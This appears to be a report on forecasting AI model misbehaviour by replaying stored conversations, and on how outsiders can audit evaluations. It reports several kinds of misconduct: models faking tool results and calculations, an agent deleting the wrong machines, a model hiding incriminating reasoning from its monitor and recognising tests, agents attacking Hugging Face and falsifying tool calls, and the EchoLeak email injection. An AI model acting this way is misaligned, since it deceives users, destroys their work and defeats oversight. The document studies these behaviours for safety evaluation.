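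The auditor would depend on the company's own retention policy for users' conversations. If that policy resembled those of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the chats left from the model's first months would mainly be ones that had been saved or flagged, and the auditor would have to show that reading them was reasonably necessary for a compliance audit.

An inspector in the EU could expect more from a company that began selling a hiring tool there in January 2028. In June, the company should still have its test logs, its signed test reports and all the usage logs under its control, because it would have to keep each usage log for at least six months. The law would therefore ensure better records for software that ranks job applicants than for a model that might help with a cyberattack.

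## Replaying stored conversations through a new model

OpenAI can replay some ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while they are still stored, to forecast how its next model will behave. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and they tested it on the GPT-5 series by comparing forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. Three of the team published a forerunner, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. The later study slightly refines its categories of misaligned behaviour.

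### The five steps

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, objects to the answer, and then asks what the cheaper one would cost over two years.

1. **Sample prefixes.** Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations and keep everything up to and including each one. If they draw the question about the two-year cost, they delete GPT-5.2's answer and whatever followed.
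2. **Generate a response.** The new model, GPT-5.4, answers the question, with software and tools as close as possible to those in ChatGPT. It might do the sum honestly, or it might resort to calculator hacking and pretend to have searched the web.
3. **Audit.** An automated system looks through the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate rates.** The team adds any new kind to its list, fixes the grader's instructions and counts. If calculator hacking appears in 20 of 100,000 responses, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
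5. **Compare after release.** The same grader, with the same instructions, scores GPT-5.4's real conversations.

In the study, GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last response in each conversation, checking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming first-hand experience of the physical world.

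The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying information. The team excluded conversations from OpenAI employees, from users who do not let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex. It also excluded Temporary Chats and any conversation with an attachment.

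The comparison after release excludes the same kinds of conversations, so it cannot reveal errors caused by leaving them out. For example, if people who opt out ask about more sensitive matters, both the forecast and the measured rate would omit their conversations, and the two could still agree perfectly. Both would also omit a shop's refund agent, because it runs through the API.

### How good the forecasts were

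The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which cover nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, the real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the benchmarks in seven (54%). When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, for example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 responses, the rate replay had forecast, while the benchmark scores had become slightly worse. Neither method predicted that disallowed sexual content would increase with GPT-5.2.

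These percentages make the benchmarks look a little worse than they were. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect benchmark score, so the benchmarks implied no change and were counted as wrong. In the ten other cases, replay was right nine times and the benchmarks seven. Some of the changes in extremism may also have been due to chance. For example, the fall from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 means about four instances and then two in samples of roughly 200,000.

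In a forum post about the work, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to their study of GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release. The other nine are retrospective, meaning the team made the forecasts when the real conversations were already available. Replay got all four GPT-5.4 cases right, and the benchmarks got two of them right.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

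| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, predicting that the rate would fall when it tripled.

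Across all 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between the forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad order right will have one. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

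In the formal test, replay was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue (p = 0.66). It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but did worse by wider margins in the other nine. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about large changes, but a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much, and so can't know when to trust replay over the previous model's rate.

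### The registered predictions

Like the RCT-DUPLICATE team, Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and statistical tests before seeing the results. They predicted that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did, and better than forecasts based on the Production Benchmarks. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour from GPT-5.4 would occur in ChatGPT at a rate above about 3 per 100,000.

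For the first two hypotheses, the team scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If the forecast rate is p and the grader finds K cases in N responses, the score is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Errors on common behaviours tend to affect the score most, because those behaviours involve many more cases. Fabricated facts had the largest effect on the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates, and replay would have had the better total without that category.

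The team then took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and calculated how often the average would favour replay at least this strongly if each difference were equally likely to go either way. The nine categories in the benchmark comparison allow 512 combinations of signs. In the final analysis, 24 of them favoured replay at least as strongly as the real data, so p = 24/512, or 0.047.

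That analysis differed from the one the team had registered. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April, so the team made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome.

After the results came in, the team found two mistakes. It had calculated the benchmark forecasts incorrectly, and it had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made replay look better by comparison.

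| Version of the analysis | p, replay against previous rates | p, replay against benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the final benchmark result should not be called confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold. A confirmatory test follows a procedure fixed in advance, and the team changed the calculation after seeing the outcomes. There is little reason to suspect the corrections themselves, since both counted against the team's own method, but the p-value no longer has the guarantee that preregistration was meant to provide.

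The benchmarks were also a fairly weak baseline on this measure, because they weren't designed to estimate rates in everyday use. To get forecasts from them, the team fitted a line for each category through only three points, one for each earlier model. GPT-5.4's perfect benchmark score for non-violent wrongdoing gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### Where the errors came from

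A replay can go wrong because people used the new model differently from the old one, or because the replay software differed from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. With 5.4 → 5.2 standing for GPT-5.4's responses to prefixes from GPT-5.2's users, the full error is a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4) / real rate

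The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, because only the prefixes differ. In the second, the model and prefixes are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay environment.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. Without the environment's errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. This is fairly encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, as in medical emulations, so a good forecast does not prove that the replay was realistic.

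The age of the conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from the whole period in which people used the older model, which gave them wide coverage. They later found that the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Using only the latest conversations might therefore give better forecasts, but the evidence is confounded because OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these periods.

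### Simulating an agent's tools

Since an unreleased agent can't safely use live systems, Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' replies, an approach they took from earlier research on agents. If the agent tries to open a file, the second model supplies the contents.

They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. The simulator could have four aids:

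- the original session, so that an identical request could get an identical reply, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of tool requests and replies from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the same prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Each aid the team tested separately also seemed to help.

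This shows that the simulation could fool GPT-5.4, but a better judge might detect more. OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. It chose the simulated ending 42% of the time for Sol, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, and 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. A plausible reply can also be wrong. For example, the simulator might report that a command worked when the real system would have refused it.

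As a more direct check, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about, within error bars". But this is probably an easy case, because a model is likely to make many of the same requests as before, and the simulator can copy the answers. The original session helps less when a new model makes different requests, and its behaviour is most likely to have changed in those sessions.

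### Whether the model can tell

In its research on metagaming, which is reasoning about how one will be graded or monitored, OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. To see whether replay avoids this problem, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations, replays of them and traditional evaluations. The traditional evaluations included programming tasks, competition mathematics and tests designed to tempt a model into cheating or scheming.

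A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved schoolwork or people trying out what the model could do.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought. The model reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of attempts at the traditional alignment tests. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of those attempts. On all three measures, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

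These results are strong evidence that replayed chats seem more natural to a model than most artificial tests do. But they do not explain why replay forecast better than the Production Benchmarks, which were not part of this comparison. OpenAI says that many of its usual tests also come from real conversations and don't have this problem.

Even a real conversation can look like a test when something unexpected happens. A reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues mentions a tool returning an error and a file changing after the model last read it. A poor tool simulator could produce many such events.

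### Later releases

OpenAI has continued to use replay but has not always checked its estimates afterwards. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations through the new model and published the estimated rates. It then changed the replay software so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's real behaviour. That release therefore lacked the fifth step, which makes a replay a testable forecast. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such comparisons possible in future.

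For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the same prefixes through both Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared the results, so that errors affecting both models equally would cancel out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that unsafe responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant change in disallowed content. Both forecast changes are tentative, because OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not adjust for the number of categories. At that level, a test of ten categories with no real changes would flag about one category on average.

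The replay software seemed to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own chats, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

Replay also indicated that Sol, when used as a coding agent, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Sol, it found increases of similar size. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others and started deleting work on them. Some of the replayed sessions came from people already using an early version of Sol, so the result was only partly a forecast.

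For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, although Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

But Astra's chain of thought also raised the possibility of a test more often. This evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. Evaluation awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but this check would miss any awareness that didn't appear in the chain of thought.

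OpenAI considers the judge's figure of 42.6% to be better evidence on this point than the comparison with the original sessions. But the judge was Sol, and Astra may be better than Sol at spotting a simulation. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, where language models also simulated the tools, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

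The monitor relies on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Realistic prefixes do not solve this problem. A low count also cannot show whether a model has learned to behave well or only to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that monitors catch.

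### How rare is too rare

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds to find, and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the smallest rate θ that satisfies:

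P[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.005

For a sample of N = 700,000 responses, θ is about 2.9 per 100,000. A behaviour that occurs at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only one in 200 such samples.

The 700,000 conversations were real and took place after GPT-5.4's release, and the audit of them found nothing new, as the team had predicted. A developer that wants to find problems before release may have fewer conversations to replay. The study included only about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, and for a replay of that size the same rule gives a threshold of about 10 per 100,000.

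OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain three or four cases on average. It would have a 97% chance of containing at least one, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of containing the ten that the audit is supposed to need.

The assumption that the audit never misses a behavior with ten cases is generous. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a retrospective test in which it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common. If calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.4, the audit might well have missed it, because the replay put its rate in that model at 1.7 per 100,000, or three or four cases in 200,000 responses.

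Replay at its present scale is nearly useless for very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including one, and a developer would need to replay about 30 million for a 95% chance. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for this in the estimate. If researchers sampled risky conversations 50 times as often as others, they would give each one a fiftieth of the weight. This would help only if they could recognise the risky conversations in advance.

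### Everyday rates and stress tests

Even a perfect replay would not reproduce the results of most safety evaluations. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in the Production Benchmarks, but its harassment rate in ordinary use was 0.063%, more than 300 times lower. Both figures can be correct because the benchmark prompts are deliberately difficult, while replayed conversations contain whatever people asked.

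In the refund test, the agent paid 3% of impostors who pressed it for money. Suppose that one in 1,000 real refund conversations involves such an impostor, and that the agent pays them just as often. A replay would then produce 3 of these payments per 100,000 conversations, which is close to the lowest rate that an audit of 700,000 responses can reliably detect. A developer could not calculate the 3% from that rate without knowing how many customers were impostors, because the rate would be the same if impostors were ten times rarer and the agent paid 30% of them.

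A shop needs the everyday rate to predict how much money it will lose next month. But if a criminal group discovers the weakness and sends 10,000 impostors in a week, the everyday rate will be badly wrong, and the stress test will be a much better guide to the damage. OpenAI therefore describes replay as a complement to stress tests and red-teaming, and still uses all three before a release.

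## Whether people outside the company can check

Academics at Brigham and Women's Hospital ran the RCT-DUPLICATE emulations on insurance claims that the drugs' manufacturers did not control. The trial results were public, so the team could check them against the claims without a manufacturer's help. An AI developer usually holds both the evaluation and the records of use. If it reports that its agent pays 3% of impostors, an outsider who doubts the figure has to ask the developer for both the test transcripts and the deployment conversations that might contradict it.

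This difference arises because medicine has a third party that AI usually lacks. When a patient collects a prescription, the pharmacy sends a claim to an insurer without involving the drug's manufacturer. A ChatGPT conversation goes straight to OpenAI, and often only the user and OpenAI have a copy.

### How researchers get claims data

Two of the databases in RCT-DUPLICATE, Optum's Clinformatics and MarketScan, are commercial products that researchers can license. The third contained claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. All three held only de-identified records, so the hospital's ethics board approved the studies without requiring patients' consent.

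American privacy law prevents the team from sharing patient-level data, but Wang and Schneeweiss say they will consider requests to reproduce their findings inside their own computing environment. A sceptic could also license the same database and redo the analysis from the beginning.

Some health data stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility where approved researchers can analyse records under supervision. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of intensive-care patients in Bern whose encrypted records went to such a facility at ETH Zurich.

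There seems to be no similar standing arrangement for AI logs that would let a qualified researcher apply for a de-identified sample of a developer's recent conversations. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only black-box access, so they can send a system inputs and read its outputs, while internal teams may see the whole model and how the company trained it. Black-box access lets researchers rerun a public test on a released model, but it doesn't let them see what the model did for other people.

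### A test with public conversations

A public collection of chats is a partial substitute for private logs. In 2023 and 2024, WildChat offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who agreed to have their anonymised conversations published. Williams and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use these old chats to forecast how newer models would behave. They replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use after each release.

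Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, significantly more often than chance, but were still wrong more than a third of the time.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either, so the team repeated the grading without it. For the misaligned behaviours, such as lying about tools, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the comparison covered fewer than 20 categories and could easily have missed a real effect. Williams and colleagues expect the chain of thought to matter more for some categories than for others.

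These results may not apply to agents. WildChat contains ordinary chats, without a shop's database or an agent's calls to it, so nobody could use it to find out how often a refund agent skips its identity check.

The results may not apply to other developers' models. WildChat's users talked to earlier OpenAI models, so their requests may be more like those of today's ChatGPT users than those of Claude or Gemini users. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of OpenAI's models especially well, and encourage other developers to run the same comparison on their own data.

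An outsider could have made the WildChat forecasts for a released model, but only OpenAI could check their accuracy, because that required the rates from its private conversations.

### Published totals

Developers sometimes publish rates of misbehavior without the conversations behind them. Williams and colleagues, for example, report how often several GPT-5 models misbehaved in each of 20 categories. A reader can check calculations based on these rates, such as how often a forecast got the direction of change right. Because the team registered its forecasts publicly, a reader can also check whether it changed them later.

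Readers outside the company cannot check the rates. The team found its own copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, but an outsider who saw only the wrong figure would have had little reason to question it. Outsiders also cannot regrade any of the conversations to see whether the grader's verdicts were reasonable.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators generally need a company's invitation to see more than the public does, though Illinois will require audits from 2028. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored the models.

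METR could therefore run its own tests on models that the public could not use, and read the reasoning behind the results. For information about the companies' internal practices, it relied much more on what they chose to provide. But evaluators can test some claims about safeguards directly. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. It reported a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

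The companies in the pilot could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information. They could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of that information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it contested. It also says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

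### Shared evaluation transcripts

A developer can also let outsiders read the transcripts of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test attacked Hugging Face's systems. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. The transcripts came from a test rather than from customers, so sharing them raised fewer privacy problems.

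The investigators could use the transcripts to judge for themselves what the agents had done. They could not rerun the test on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI to select the transcripts. They first received about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample selected this way can show how an attack worked, but it is poor evidence of how many agents stayed out of it. After METR pointed out the limits of this dataset, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search for agents that had used a shared message board.

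To check whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a separate copy of the board and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They estimated that the set contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could do this check only because they had two records of the same events. An evaluator who receives only transcripts has no obvious way to count the missing ones.

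Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

Readers of the public report can verify much less than the investigators could. OpenAI agreed to an investigation of seven questions and could redact almost any non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, although METR's private report to the company included more than 100.

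Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this investigation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* as evidence that the question of auditors' powers remains unresolved. In their experiments, an auditor estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people gained more from extra queries and computing power than from access to the model's internal workings.

Internal access was decisive in an experiment where an auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The models were small classifiers built for the experiment, so the result may not hold for large language models. But it suggests that the access an auditor needs depends partly on how much the auditor trusts the developer. An auditor who only wants a more precise estimate of a rate may be able to use extra queries instead of deeper access.

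### Records held by customers

A customer that keeps its own records can check a model without asking the developer for data. Between May and December 2025, the Mount Sinai Health System in New York logged 2.9 million predictions from a model that estimates whether a patient will miss an appointment. The model came from Epic Systems, which sells health-record software. Mount Sinai knew which patients had turned up, so researchers could compare the predictions with actual attendance.

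Overall, the model was only moderately good at distinguishing patients who would miss an appointment from those who would attend. It did particularly badly for evening appointments, predicting that patients would miss 31.7% of them when they missed 58.5%. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so an overall figure would have hidden the problem. One of the study's many authors works for Epic, the model's developer, so the study was not fully independent.

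A shop could check its refund agent in much the same way. It has the customer database and hears about fraud later, so it may learn which customers were impostors, which the developer usually cannot. However, its results would apply only to its own customers and instructions. Estimating a rate for all the developer's customers would require records from many businesses, and those that keep good logs may also set up their agents most carefully.

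### What a useful record would contain

The Mount Sinai study was one of four trials of MedLog, a proposed standard for recording the use of medical AI. Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as the chain of thought, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. Hospitals can add an outcome weeks later and link the records from successive steps of an agent's task.

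In Bern, these records revealed a weakness that an earlier evaluation had largely missed. BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure, relies partly on laboratory results. Its developers had tested whether the timing of measurements distorted its predictions and found only a minor effect, but they had excluded moments when important measurements were missing. Noori and colleagues looked at patients on the ward whose circulation would fail within eight hours. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor might have taken the falling score as a sign of recovery.

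*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a more detailed set of records for investigating harm caused by agents. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to extract confidential data. Public accounts of the flaw omit the agent's logs and reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

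The table compares the two proposals with what someone would need to check a safety evaluation.

| Information | Why it matters | MedLog | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Another version may behave differently | Core field | In every incident report |
| Settings, such as temperature | They can change the result | Partly covered | In the report, unless sensitive |
| System prompt and user's messages | They define the situation | Part of the inputs | Kept for investigators |
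| Chain of thought | It may reveal why the model acted | Optional | Kept for investigators |
| Tool responses | The agent acted on them | Optional | Kept for investigators |
| Tool state before and after | It shows what the agent changed | No separate field | Kept for investigators |
| Later outcome | It may show whether harm followed | When feasible | No separate field |
| Grader version and instructions | Another grader may give another rate | No separate field | No separate field |

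Neither proposal has a field for the grader, probably because both are meant for recording use, not repeating tests. OpenAI's recomputed rates for GPT-5 suggest that the grader's version and instructions matter as much as the model's when checking an evaluation.

For agents, the order of events matters too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an incident as the whole sequence of steps that led to it, because the text that misled an agent may exist only briefly, and keeping tamper-resistant records of changes to an agent's memory. The Hugging Face investigation supports this advice. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls the agents had deliberately falsified. The cases it found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

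### Privacy and security

A record with all these fields would be much more sensitive than a bare transcript. An agent's log could contain a customer's emails, passwords and bank details, along with information about people who never used the agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a limited period by default, and longer if somebody needs to investigate. Incident reports would contain only redacted extracts. Developers could also keep logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

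This would help after an accident, but much less with a routine check of a year-old evaluation, because nothing would have prompted the developer to keep the logs. Ezell and colleagues also accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero data retention. They suggest strict rules on who qualifies for it could at least reduce misuse.

Hospitals using MedLog can limit the sensitive data it holds by logging only a sample of cases in full, or by deleting the details after a while and keeping summaries. MedLog can also store a reference to a patient's record instead of copying its contents, but the reference is useful only while the original data exist and nobody has altered them. This may work in a hospital that keeps patients' records for years, but if an AI company deletes a conversation after 30 days, a reference to it would then be useless.

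Removing names may not be enough to protect people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. This risk is a strong argument against publishing detailed logs, but a weaker one against letting a few approved researchers use them in a secure facility, as medical researchers already do.

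Developers also have their own secrets to protect. Noori and colleagues warn that detailed records could help attackers copy a model or find out whose data it was trained on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors nevertheless need deep access, and suggests they work at the company's offices or on devices the company monitors.

A more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip in which an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. This might suit evaluators such as the ARC Prize Foundation, which did not want Anthropic to store its private questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems that were not in public use.

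An enclave could in principle also let an outsider run a grader over stored conversations and take away only the totals. The developer would still decide which conversations to load, so the outsider would need an independent way to check that none were missing, as METR had with the message board.
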